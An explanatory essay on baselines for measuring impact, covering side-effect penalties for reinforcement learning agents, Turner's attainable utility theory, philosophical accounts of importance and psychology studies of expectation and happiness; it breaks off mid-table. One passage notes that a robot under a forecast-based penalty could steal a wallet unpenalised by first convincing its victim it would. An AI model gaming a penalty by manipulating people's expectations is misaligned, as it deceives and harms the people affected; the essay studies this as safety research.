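# Impact as Comparison: Measuring What Changed Against What Would Otherwise Have Happened

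## Measuring impact by comparison: the basic terms

The impact of an event or action is the difference it makes. Every measure of impact therefore compares what actually happened with some other state, forecast or course of events, which researchers call the baseline. Psychologists make such comparisons when they study how much an event matters to people, and so does anyone who asks who is to blame for a loss. In artificial intelligence, the subject took a technical form in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers wanted systems that would do a task while changing little else and had to decide what to measure those changes against. Different baselines give different numbers for the same event, so a machine that learns from those numbers will behave differently depending on the baseline its designer chose.

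### A sore foot and a stolen wallet

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, illustrates the choice with a ride on a crowded bus, during which person X steps on your foot and person Y steals your wallet. The total impact of the ride on you is the difference between your situation before you boarded and your situation afterwards, which here is a hurt foot and a missing wallet.

Measuring X's impact requires a different baseline, a ride on which X does nothing and everyone else behaves as they did. Y still steals the wallet on that ride, so the wallet is missing either way and X's impact is only the sore foot. The same comparison with Y doing nothing shows that Y's impact is only the stolen wallet.

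| Impact | Baseline | Foot in the baseline | Wallet in the baseline | Difference from what happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole ride | Before you boarded | Sound | Yours | Sore foot, lost wallet |
| Person X | X does nothing, Y steals | Sound | Gone | Sore foot |
| Person Y | Y does nothing, X steps on your foot | Sore | Yours | Lost wallet |

The impacts of X and Y add up to the total here only because the two acted independently. Suppose instead that they work as a pair, and Y can reach the wallet only because the pain in your foot distracts you. You would have kept the wallet if either X or Y had done nothing. Its loss therefore counts toward the impact of each, and the sum of their impacts exceeds the total harm. Measuring impact this way does not divide a fixed amount of harm among the people who contributed to it.

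In another version of the case, you know before you board that Y will steal your wallet, and you can't prevent it. You already expect to spend the rest of the day without the wallet, so measured against your expectations, the theft makes no difference. Y still caused the loss, because you would have kept the wallet if Y had done nothing.

Suppose the wallet is worth 100 and, when you boarded, you thought the theft 90 per cent likely. Your expected loss was 90, and the theft made you lose the full 100. You are therefore 10 worse off than you forecast, but 100 worse off than if Y had done nothing. Only the first figure depends on how likely you thought the theft was.

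Comparing the outcome with your forecast can also overstate a person's impact. You feel certain that Y will rob you of 100, but Y reads a newspaper and gets off at the next stop. You are 100 better off than you forecast, but Y's impact, measured against Y doing nothing, is zero, because Y did nothing.

The phrase "what would otherwise have happened" can mean either a forecast, which is what someone expected before the news arrived, or a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without a given act. A forecast is made by a particular person at a particular moment, so two passengers with different information will have different forecasts. The counterfactual depends on how the world works, although people can only estimate it. On an ordinary bus ride, the two comparisons agree about Y because hardly anyone boards a bus expecting a particular stranger to rob them.

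### Agents, rewards and side effects

Technical work on impact uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on what it does. The system is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called its environment. Time passes in steps. A state is a description of the environment at one step; in a small test world containing a vase, it might consist of the agent's square, the vase's square, and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, such as moving one square left, and receives a reward, a number that the designer's rule assigns to what just happened. Training pushes the agent towards a policy, a way of choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time.

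Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the standard formal model, a discounted Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r$, a transition function $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They also add a no-op action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

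When a no-op is available, a programmer can run "X does nothing". Doing nothing is much less clearly defined on a real bus, where a passenger who does nothing might stand still, or might freeze in mid-stride and fall on somebody. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna names this ambiguity as one of the obstacles to using such measures in realistic settings.

In the same interview, she defines a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective did not require. Her example is an agent that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. If it walks straight through and breaks the vase, the breakage is a side effect, because the agent could have gone round it.

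*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room. The paper acknowledges that a designer who has thought of the vase can subtract reward for breaking it, but notes that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) adds that the robot should not scratch the furniture or bump into people either. It describes listing such constraints explicitly as labour-intensive and brittle, and calls for a general heuristic instead.

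*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into two parts, which helps explain why the list is so hard to write. One part concerns the task, and designers are fairly good at writing it because the task is what they have been thinking about. The other part concerns how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task, and it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. A penalty on change in general is a coarse substitute for this second part.

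The substitute assumes that a change nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average for much the same reason. This is a claim about averages, and it applies less well when the surroundings are not how people want them, as when a house is on fire.

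Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead of forbidding change outright, so the agent can weigh the harm against the task. They reject a ban as too inflexible for a general rule. Breaking eggs is irreversible, just as breaking a vase is, so an agent strictly forbidden to make its starting state unreachable could never cook an omelette, even if its owner wanted one.

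### The penalty and its parts

Most proposals share one general form:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \cdot d(\text{actual state},\ \text{baseline state})$$

The subtracted amount is called the impact penalty, and training or planning with it is called impact regularisation. The agent receives the reward minus this penalty at every time step. Krakovna and colleagues write the scaling factor as β, while Lindner and colleagues write it as λ. The choices of $\lambda$, $d$ and the baseline are separate, and a fault in one can look like a fault in impact regularisation as a whole.

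The baseline is the state we compare with the actual one. It might be the world as it was when the agent started, the world as it would be had the agent never acted, or the world as it would be had the agent skipped its last action. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) says the baseline's purpose is to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. As in the example of X on the bus, whatever appears in both states cancels out. Vika adds that the baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be what should happen. For example, if a vase is about to slide off a shelf, a baseline in which the agent does nothing will soon contain a broken vase, even though everyone would prefer it intact.

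The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two states into a number. An obvious candidate is the difficulty of getting back from the actual state to the baseline. Write $R(x;y)$ for how easily the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$, with 1 for a state it is already in and 0 for one it can never reach. The measure is then $1 - R(\text{actual};\text{baseline})$. Krakovna and colleagues object that it hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Their alternative, relative reachability, takes every possible state and averages how much harder it has become to reach:

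$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ the baseline state and $|S|$ the number of states. This measure distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking two, but it doesn't weight each vase equally. Suppose a room has a hundred intact vases, nothing else can change except the agent's position, and a state counts as reachable if the agent can get there in any number of steps. Breaking one vase puts half of all the states permanently out of reach, so $d$ is 0.5. Breaking a second raises $d$ to 0.75, and breaking ten raises it to about 0.999, so breaking the remaining ninety adds almost nothing.

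A deviation measure also reflects a judgment about which differences matter. On AXRP, Krakovna recalls the researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the owner may mind a great deal if it is special in some way. She thinks it is probably impossible to build a useful measure that completely ignores what people value.

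The factor $\lambda$ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid each unit of impact. Suppose the agent earns 10 for walking through the vase and 9 for walking round it, and 20 for a finished omelette and 0 for no omelette. Suppose also that $d$ is 5 for either a broken vase or broken eggs. For simplicity, assume the agent incurs the penalty only once.

- With $\lambda = 1$, breaking the vase yields 5 against 9 for the detour, so the agent goes round. The omelette yields 15 against 0, so it cooks.
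- With $\lambda = 0.1$, breaking the vase yields 9.5 against 9, and the vase is lost.
- With $\lambda = 5$, the omelette yields −5 against 0, and the agent leaves the eggs alone.

Any value of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 4 gives the right behaviour in both cases. But the formula doesn't distinguish intended damage (the eggs) from a side effect (the vase). The agent spares the vase only because it gains so little by breaking it. If the shortcut were worth 10 extra points instead of 1, the agent would break the vase too at $\lambda = 1$.

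The formula also presupposes a prediction model, although it has no symbol for one. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that the agent needs this model in addition to a default world and a measure of impact. Once the agent has acted, the world in which it did nothing never comes about, so somebody has to compute it. Because even lifting a finger can alter the weather in the long run, Naiff and Goel want the measure to count only the impact that an agent can predict.

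Counterfactual comparisons therefore also involve prediction, which can blur the distinction drawn in the bus example. The two kinds of prediction differ in what they assume. Your forecast on boarding took account of everything you knew, including Y's plan to rob you. An estimate of the counterfactual uses the same knowledge but supposes that Y does nothing. You can be certain that Y will steal your wallet and also that you would have kept it if Y had done nothing.

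### Three questions about impact

People who disagree about the right baseline are sometimes answering different questions. They may want a definition of impact to capture what feels like a big deal to someone, what an agent is responsible for, or what a designer should penalise an AI system for, and the best baseline may differ for each.

The forecast is the natural point of comparison for measuring what feels like a big deal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, holds roughly that people feel an impact when news changes how well they expect to be able to get what they want. The forewarned passenger fits that account. The passenger loses just as much in the theft, but felt the impact earlier, on learning of Y's plan.

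Judging responsibility requires a counterfactual, and probably more. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg built and tested a computational model of how people judge whether one person helped or hindered another. The model combines an inference about what the person intended with a simulation of what would have happened otherwise. They argue that the simulation is critical to understanding whether someone actually helped or hindered. Both intention and the counterfactual matter in the bus example, where X may have stumbled and Y certainly did not. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) study another influence on these judgements, which is how easily someone else could have taken the person's place.

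Omissions are harder to judge. Vika compares the do-nothing baseline to an AI system that was never deployed. If someone dies in the meantime, she argues, the system isn't responsible and the death isn't part of its impact. That seems right for an undeployed system, but a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown also has zero impact against a do-nothing baseline, and most people would want a definition of responsibility to include that death.

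The penalty question differs from the other two because the agent acts on the answer. Krakovna observes that total impact, the whole-ride row of the table, would make a poor penalty because the agent would lose reward for what everybody else does. A robot on the bus would then have a reason to stop Y, but also to take a sandwich away from the passenger beside it, because an eaten sandwich is also a change. If the penalty instead depends on a forecast of what people expect, the robot can steal the wallet without being penalized by convincing you beforehand that it will.

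## Impact as a departure from what was expected

In *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated posts begun in 2019, Alex Turner argues for measuring impact against what was expected. He wanted to know how AI systems might do catastrophic harm, and thought he first had to explain why only some events seem like big deals to people. He used thought experiments that involve imagining being someone in an odd situation and asking how big a deal it is. He tried the first part on about twenty people, and he concedes that some of his conclusions may hold only for people whose minds work like his.

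### Growing up under a doomed sun

Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, asks readers to imagine the sun going supernova, though he acknowledges that it has too little mass to do so. The explosion would be a disaster for anyone on Earth but could leave an alien near another star unaffected.

Turner then supposes that we had grown up expecting the sun to explode. Finding out that it won't would be a very big deal. In fact we grew up expecting it to keep shining, so its survival has no impact on us. He concludes that impact must be comparative.

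In both versions, the sun survives, everybody lives, and life is worth the same to them. Only their expectations differ, yet one population is overjoyed and the other doesn't notice. If impact depended only on what happened, or on how good it was, both populations would feel the same, so impact must also depend on what they expected.

But the two populations differ in other ways too. People who grew up believing the sun was doomed would not have saved money or planned for old age, and the news would disrupt their lives as well as change their expectations. A reader commenting on Turner's next post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, suggested that members of a doomsday cult are more likely to wonder what to do next than to celebrate when the predicted date passes. Turner found it hard to believe that anyone would be indifferent to the news that their family was not about to die.

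A shorter version of the story removes the difference in upbringing. On Monday astronomers announce that the sun will explode on Friday, and on Wednesday they find a mistake in their calculations. People are overjoyed that evening, even though their prospects are the same as on Sunday, when nobody was overjoyed. Their relief makes sense only in comparison with what they expected on Tuesday.

### What people compare

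According to Turner, people judge how big a deal something is by asking "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" He calls that ability attainable utility, where "utility" is the economist's word for how much someone values an outcome.

"Ability" here means what you can realistically expect to achieve, given what you know and what you are likely to do. Suppose a safe contains £1,000,000, and you have one guess at its six-digit code. You are physically able to enter the right code, but it is one of a million, so the safe is worth £1 to you on average. If someone empties it before you guess, the best outcome open to you falls by £1,000,000, but your expectation falls by only £1. On Turner's account, you feel the £1 loss.

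In technical terms, Turner identifies felt impact with the temporal difference error, a quantity that reinforcement learning systems use to correct their predictions. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Sutton, who first characterised it as the difference between one prediction and the next. Applied to a person who has just heard some news, it comes to

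$$\text{felt impact} = V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

where $V$ is the person's estimate of how well things will go for them. Take a commuter who leaves home at eight and expects to reach work at nine. At twenty past eight he meets a traffic jam and realises that he won't arrive until half past nine. His prediction changes at twenty past eight, and that is when his heart sinks. If he does arrive at half past nine, his arrival tells him nothing new.

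The formula compares forecasts, and a forecast can stay the same while the world changes. A candle burning at the usual rate gets shorter every hour, but its owner expected that when she lit it, so her forecast doesn't change.

This view also dates an impact to when we learn of an event, which may be long after it happened. In another of Turner's examples, we learn one day that people are being tortured on a faraway planet called Iniron. The torture might have gone on for centuries, but we feel the impact on the day we hear of it, because that is when we find out that the world is worse, by our own standards, than we had thought.

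### Pebbles and asteroids

The impact of an event also depends on what a person wants. Turner illustrates this with the Pebblehoarders, imaginary robots on the planet Pebblia who value only collections of pebbles. One day all their pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which they consider worthless. The universe now seems empty of value to a Pebblehoarder who doesn't know how to make more pebbles, while a human sees the change as a geological curiosity. The torture on Iniron horrifies humans but doesn't matter to the Pebblehoarders, because it doesn't affect any pebbles.

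An asteroid that destroys the Earth is different, because a dead robot can't hoard pebbles. Turner therefore divides impact into two parts. Value impact matters to agents with goals like yours, while objective impact matters to agents in your position almost whatever their goals are. The asteroid produces each of the four possible combinations:

| Who hears that the asteroid is coming | Value impact | Objective impact |
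| --- | --- | --- |
| A human on Earth | Yes: everyone they love will die | Yes: they will die |
| A Pebblehoarder on Earth | No | Yes: it will die and hoard nothing more |
| A human on Pebblia | Yes: everyone they love will die | No |
| A Pebblehoarder on Pebblia | No | No |

"Objective" is a slightly misleading name for the second kind of impact, which still depends on the agent's situation. Finding $100 in the street is objectively impactful for the finder, since money serves almost any purpose, but no one else gains from it. Everyday events usually have both kinds of impact. A promotion brings a post you care about as well as cash. Turner allows one exception, an agent that regards every outcome as equally good and so would not mind the asteroid. He considers such agents contrived and notes that they wouldn't do much.

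### Why a change in the world is not enough

Most earlier work on side effects treated impact as a change in the state of the world, such as a vase breaking. Turner himself took this approach in 2018, when he proposed measuring impact by whether objects turn into different kinds of object. He later listed cases where that rule goes wrong, including losing your keys, being stuck in a locked room, failing a crucial exam and having your heart broken. These events matter to us even though nothing turns into a different kind of object. Conversely, rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be a huge physical change, but it wouldn't matter to us.

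A better list of physical features might handle these cases, so Turner also argues against every such list. The argument relies on the idea of an ontology, a person's inventory of what the world consists of. Suppose people feel impacts by comparing two descriptions of the world. The descriptions use either the person's current ontology or one that stays fixed when the person's beliefs change.

Turner argues against the first possibility with a thought experiment. He asks you to imagine that you have no idea what anything consists of, though you can still get through the day, and that you receive a $20,000 bonus. He then asks you to imagine receiving it in your normal state of mind. He predicts that it feels just as good both times. If the feeling depended on your current inventory of the world, losing that inventory should have changed the feeling.

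Turner argues against the second by describing an ontological crisis, in which someone reads about physics and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. If people used a fixed ontology to feel impacts, such a crisis wouldn't change those feelings. He went through one about two years earlier and remembers being unsure what was a big deal until it ended.

Attainable utility explains both cases. The bonus will pay your rent no matter what money is made of, so your confusion about atoms doesn't affect your prospects. The crisis makes you doubt that anything is worth wanting, so you can't tell whether your prospects have improved.

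The evidence is thin, since half of it is a prediction about what readers will imagine and the other half is one man's memory. The two sides may also be closer than they look. Someone who prefers world states could weight each change by how much people care about it, though Turner responds that this is a more complicated version of his own theory. He grants that something physical has to differ for an event to feel impactful, and that nobody had offered the world-state measures, which were designed for machines, as a theory of human feeling. Even so, when he finished the series he was 95 per cent confident that attainable utility correctly describes how people feel impacted.

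### The arithmetic of good and bad news

The supernova example becomes exact once it has numbers. Let survival be worth 100 to you and the explosion 0, and let $p$ be the probability you give to the explosion. Before you hear anything, your expected value is $100(1-p)$. The two possible pieces of news change it as follows:

$$\text{explosion: } 0 - 100(1-p) = -100(1-p)$$

$$\text{survival: } 100 - 100(1-p) = +100p$$

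| Your probability of an explosion | Expected value beforehand | News of explosion | News of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | −99 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | −50 | +50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | −1 | +99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +100 |

We are in the first row, where survival has zero impact. People who grew up under a doomed sun are in the last row, where the explosion has zero impact. An event you were certain of doesn't change your estimate, however good or bad it is. In every row the two figures are 100 apart, which is the difference in value between living and dying. Your expectation only determines how much of that difference you would feel as loss if the news were bad, and how much as relief if it were good.

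Averaged over both outcomes, using your own probabilities, the change is always zero:

$$p \times \big(-100(1-p)\big) + (1-p) \times 100p = 0$$

The average change must be zero, because if you expected tomorrow's news to raise your estimate on average, you would already have reason to raise it today. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is $200p(1-p)$. This is 50 when the chances are even, about 2 when $p$ is 0.01, and 0 when you are certain.

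When people learn of an event gradually, its impact is spread over several pieces of news. Suppose you initially think the sun cannot explode. Astronomers then persuade you that the chance is 0.5, later that it is 0.9, and finally the sun explodes. Your estimate of the future's value falls by 50, then 40, then 10. Someone who heard none of the warnings loses the same 100 all at once.

The size of an impact depends on the stakes as well as the odds, so impact is not the same as surprise. Any particular order of a thoroughly shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, but the order you deal has no impact unless you have a bet on it.

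### Someone who foresaw everything

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, similarly thinks people find new information impactful when it changes how good they expect their future to be, though he adds that humans are messy and that uncertainty about the future also tends to feel impactful. He points out that if people always knew exactly what was going to happen, nothing could be impactful, because no information could change their expectations. In the table, such a person is always in the first or last row and only hears the news that scores zero.

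Turner accepts Shah's reading of his theory. He replies that the theory describes when and how people feel impacted, and that building an agent that has little impact on people is a separate problem.

The consequence is less strange than it may seem, because someone who foresaw everything would still have good days and bad days. A toothache would hurt even if she had expected it for a year. She would lack only the surprise of learning that her life will go better or worse than she had thought.

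This view is harder to accept in the case of Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth who foresaw the fall of Troy but whom nobody believed. One reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* suggested that Cassandra may be frustrated at having so little influence, but that she hasn't received demoralising information. On Turner's account, she felt the impact when she had the vision, and she feels no further impact on the night the city burns. If she had known from birth, she would never have felt it. Many people would still expect her to be distraught that night. Experiments could test whether foreknowledge makes real feelings fade in this way.

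Someone who could foresee everything also couldn't use felt impact to decide what to do. If a doctor knows that she will apply a tourniquet and save her patient, applying it doesn't change her forecast, so she feels no impact. To see why she should apply it, she has to compare that outcome with what would happen if she didn't.

### Objections from Turner's readers

One reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* struggled to see how its claim was not a tautology. If "getting what I want" covers everything a person cares about, nothing can be a big deal to them without affecting it. Turner agreed, but defended the claim as a reminder because almost everyone who had written about impact had thought about vases and overlooked people's ability to get what they want.

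That is a fair defence of writing the post, but it doesn't fit well with his 95 per cent. A tautology is certain and describes nothing in particular. The theory can be wrong about people only if we can find out what they want without first asking what feels like a big deal to them, and Turner had said little about what wanting is. When a reader asked, he cited a University of Michigan experiment that found separate brain circuits in rats for wanting food and for liking it. Rats without the liking circuit ate just as much but never licked their lips with satisfaction. Rats without the wanting circuit seemed to enjoy food when they got it but made little effort to get it. Turner imagined losing the ability to like things, which seemed terrible to him but not the worst thing possible, since he also cares about the world beyond his own enjoyment. Losing the ability to want things seemed more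 like losing the ability to act on his plans.

Another reader gave the example of a taxi driver whose plans for the next half-hour change completely when a passenger names an address, even though one address is no better than another. The reader called this impactful. Turner said that it feels like learning something, and that he was not trying to describe how much people's plans change.

In the taxi example, the disagreement is mostly about a word, but it becomes more serious when the stakes are larger. Suppose your employer is going to post you to either Leeds or Bristol for ten years, and you think you would be equally happy in either. You then get a letter assigning you to Leeds. Your expected value hasn't changed, so by Turner's formula the letter has no impact. Most people would call it a very big deal, because it determines where they will live and whom they will meet. Turner could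 answer that they are reporting a different feeling, but then his theory covers less of what people mean by "a big deal" than it first seemed to.

In a third case, a reader imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants' joy and suffering exactly cancel out by your own moral standards. You can't affect the planet and never could. You learn that something vaporised it long ago. The reader said that this still feels like a big deal, and suggested that the feeling is only a rough proxy for a change in what we value, so contrived cases can trigger it by mistake. Turner said that it didn't feel at all impactful to him, but that he had explained the feeling only through examples, so he couldn't be sure he and the reader meant the same one.

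Introspection can't take the argument further, but the arithmetic suggests why the two reactions might differ. Suppose the lost joy counts as −50 and the end of the suffering as +50. The net change is zero, which matches Turner's reaction. Someone who responds to each separately has reacted to 100 points of change. The formula rules this out because it combines everything a person cares about into one number. Turner later had doubts about that kind of model. On AXRP in 2021, he said that human goals are not necessarily well described as maximising an objective. He noted that one can trivially describe them that way by inventing an objective that gives 1 to whatever actually happened and 0 to everything else, but that tells us little.

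The most familiar difficulty is an expected death. A man has been dying for months, and by the last week his family puts his chance of recovery at 1 per cent. If his recovery would be worth 100 to them, his death lowers their expected value by 1. Turner's account provides a good partial reply. The family lost the other 99 in stages, at the diagnosis and with each bad scan, and people often say they began grieving long before the death. But this reply concerns when the family felt the loss, and it doesn't make the death a small matter.

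### Krakovna's objection

Krakovna thinks that Turner's definition leaves out something more basic. "Change in my ability to get what I want" does not specify what the change is measured from, or whether a gain should count the same as a loss. Shah had read it as a comparison with the person's situation just before, with gains positive and losses negative. Krakovna points out that another formula fits the same words:

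$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[V(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s,\text{noop})]\,\big|$$

Here $V$ measures how well the person can get what they want, $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the agent's action, and noop is the action of doing nothing. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a loss counts as a positive number.

The two readings can give very different results even when both measure a change in the same people's ability to get what they want. Suppose the sun will explode unless a spacecraft's crew presses a button, and everybody is certain they will. They do. By Shah's reading the impact is 100 − 100 = 0, because things went as everyone expected. By Krakovna's formula it is |100 − 0| = 100, because without the crew everyone would have died. Krakovna's formula would also give 100 to a crew that blew up a healthy sun, since it ignores the direction of the change.

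Krakovna is right about the one-sentence definition. Turner's other remarks settle the matter for human feelings but not for machines. The temporal difference error is the difference between a person's new estimate and their previous one, while the penalty Turner designed for AI agents compares each action with doing nothing.

Her other point, that a person may not have one definite forecast, applies even to feelings. When somebody's behaviour surprises her, she says, she often hears a voice in her head insisting that it was predictable and that she should have known better. Suppose one part of you gave the explosion a probability of 0.2 and another part gave it 0.9. The sun's survival is then worth +20 or +90, depending on which forecast we use. Shah, who would compare an agent's conduct with what people expected of it, agrees that the idea is fuzzy and that nobody has a clear way to put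 it into code.

### Importance without anyone's expectations

Philosophers who write about importance usually define it without reference to what anyone expected. In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, for example, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane holds that a thing is important to the extent that it makes a difference to the overall intrinsic value in some domain, compared with the other things in that domain. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, apart from what it leads to. One way to measure the difference, he says, is to ask how much value would have been lost or gained if the thing had never existed.

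The same event can be important in one domain and trivial in another. A slip of the tongue that offends a client may ruin your career but have no historical importance. Importance also depends on how something compares with other things. Kahane remarks that the playwright Ben Jonson would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's wider influence had been the same.

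Kahane and Turner agree that moving matter around is not enough. Kahane imagines a device that lets us change the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies where nothing lives or ever could. It would give us immense causal power, but he argues that using it would be as pointless as rolling a rock up a hill forever. Turner uses the example of jumbled stars to make much the same point.

Kahane's account of importance and Turner's measure of impact differ on works that nobody knows about. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his work after his death, and Brod refused. Kahane says that if Brod had obeyed, Kafka would have been less important, because he would not have influenced later writers. But he would still have been an extraordinarily important literary figure, because he would have written landmarks of European literature, even if no one knew it. By Turner's measure, books that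 nobody knows about have no impact on readers, since they change nobody's expectations.

Kahane can easily explain the impact of both the foreseen death and the sun's survival tomorrow. If the man's life had value, its loss makes the same difference whether the family had a year's warning or none. If the sun did not survive, nearly everything of value on Earth would be gone.

That second verdict raises a problem, because Kahane also holds that important things merit attention and concern in proportion to their importance. The sun's survival would then deserve a great deal of attention every day, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain from that. Attention does more good where the outcome is in doubt or somebody can change it. A mind that reacts mainly to departures from its forecasts would therefore often direct its attention sensibly, but it would also overlook some things it shouldn't.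 A disease that kills about the same number of people every year surprises nobody, but those deaths are as great a loss as they would be if the disease had appeared last week.

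## Whether expected events do feel smaller

In Turner's formula, felt impact is the change in how well you expect things to go. This implies that people react more strongly to good or bad news the less they expected it. It also implies, more boldly, that an event you were certain of has no felt impact when it happens. Turner supported both implications with thought experiments. Since the 1990s, psychologists and economists have measured how expectations affect feelings and choices, mostly with small sums of money, exam grades, and gifts such as mugs.

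### Dopamine and juice

The reward prediction error is the outcome minus the expectation. If you expect £5 and get £8, the error is +£3, and if you get £5, it is zero. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) describes it as a teaching signal for learning by trial and error. The temporal difference error, which Turner identifies with felt impact, applies the same subtraction to predictions about all future rewards.

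The classic evidence that brains compute something similar comes from Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues, who recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey received a drop of juice without warning, the neurons fired in a burst. The researchers then gave a signal, such as a light, before each drop. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the neurons fired in response to it and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't come, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

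This matches Turner's formula closely. The neurons don't respond when fully expected juice arrives. They respond to the earliest sign that it is coming, just as the commuter is disappointed in the traffic jam and not on arrival. But a monkey may enjoy juice that its dopamine neurons don't respond to, so researchers have to ask people to find out about feelings.

### Happiness during a gambling game

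In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with two equally likely results. One choice, for example, was between a guaranteed 0p and a gamble that would win 65p or lose 36p. Anyone who gambled waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, participants used a slider to rate how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

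The participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier. Their mean rating was 60 at the beginning and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be due to chance. What did predict their ratings was a combination of recent rewards and expectations:

$$\text{Happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

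Here $t$ is the current trial and $j$ counts the trials up to it. $CR$ is the certain sum, if the person chose it. If they gambled, $EV$ is the average value of the gamble and $RPE$ is the reward prediction error, the result minus that average. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are how much each term affects a given person, and $w_0$ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 received five trials ago had 8 per cent of the effect of £1 just now.

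The equation explained 47 per cent of the variation in an average participant's ratings. All three weights were positive on average, and prediction errors had a larger weight than the gambles' expected values. Getting nothing therefore lowered happiness when the alternative was winning £2 but raised it when the alternative was losing £2.

Twenty-one people played a version that hid the results of about half the gambles. Choosing a gamble with good prospects made them happier even when they never learned the result. When they did see it, the same result felt worse if they had expected more. Rutledge and colleagues also put a shorter game on smartphones, which 18,420 unpaid people played for points. They divided these players into 92 groups of 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on prediction errors was the larger in all but one.

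Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the laboratory experiment with 50 people after publishing their plan. The equation fitted slightly better than before, accounting for 54 per cent of the variation, and prediction errors again outweighed expected values. But it no longer clearly beat the other models, and was the best of the nine for only 26 per cent of participants. A model with rewards but no expectations was best for 20 per cent, so surprise may matter much less to some people than to others.

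The weights also conflict with Turner's arithmetic. On his account, a rise of €1 in your forecast should feel the same whether it comes from taking a promising gamble or from winning it. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues estimated that participants' happiness, on a scale from 0 to 1, responded more than twice as strongly to the prediction error (an average weight of 0.15 per euro) as to the gamble's expected value (0.06 per euro).

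Rutledge and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a delayed flight. An airline warns of a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay, with no delay otherwise, and then announces a one-hour delay. If each hour of delay counts as −1 for a passenger, Turner's formula gives −3 for the warning and +2 for the announcement. The total is −1, the same as if the airline had announced the one-hour delay straight away. With the weights from the replication, treating an hour like a euro, the warning contributes 0.06 × −3 = −0.18 and the announcement 0.15 × 2 = +0.30. The total is +0.12, so the passengers would end up happier than if nobody had mentioned a delay. Rutledge and colleagues offer this as a prediction and add that raising the possibility of such a long delay might harm the airline in other ways.

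*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Participants' happiness depended on how surprising it was to win, given the odds they had learned, and not on how much they won. Turner's formula multiplies the surprise by the stakes, so the amount should have mattered too. Size presumably matters in other settings, since people would react differently to a surprise £1 and a surprise £1,000,000, but the players in this task seem to have responded to what helped them learn.

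The link between these feelings and dopamine is still uncertain. Rutledge and colleagues scanned their participants' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals, correlated with later happiness ratings. They found no significant evidence that events affected happiness through this activity. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a later experiment by Rutledge's group in which a drug that boosted dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness.

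### Exam grades and relief from pain

An exam grade matters more to most people than 65p. William Villano, Aaron Heller and colleagues followed 249 students on introductory psychology courses for a semester. Shortly after each midterm exam, they texted the students to ask what grade they expected. Once the students had looked up their grade, they answered a short survey about their feelings every 45 minutes for up to eight and a quarter hours.

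The researchers chose their model using data from 93 students and tested it on the other 156. In the second group, they estimated these effects:

| Feelings | Effect of grade minus expected grade | Effect of the grade itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | +3.10 (p < 0.001) | +0.21 (p = 0.38) |
| Negative | −2.69 (p < 0.001) | −0.69 (p = 0.037) |

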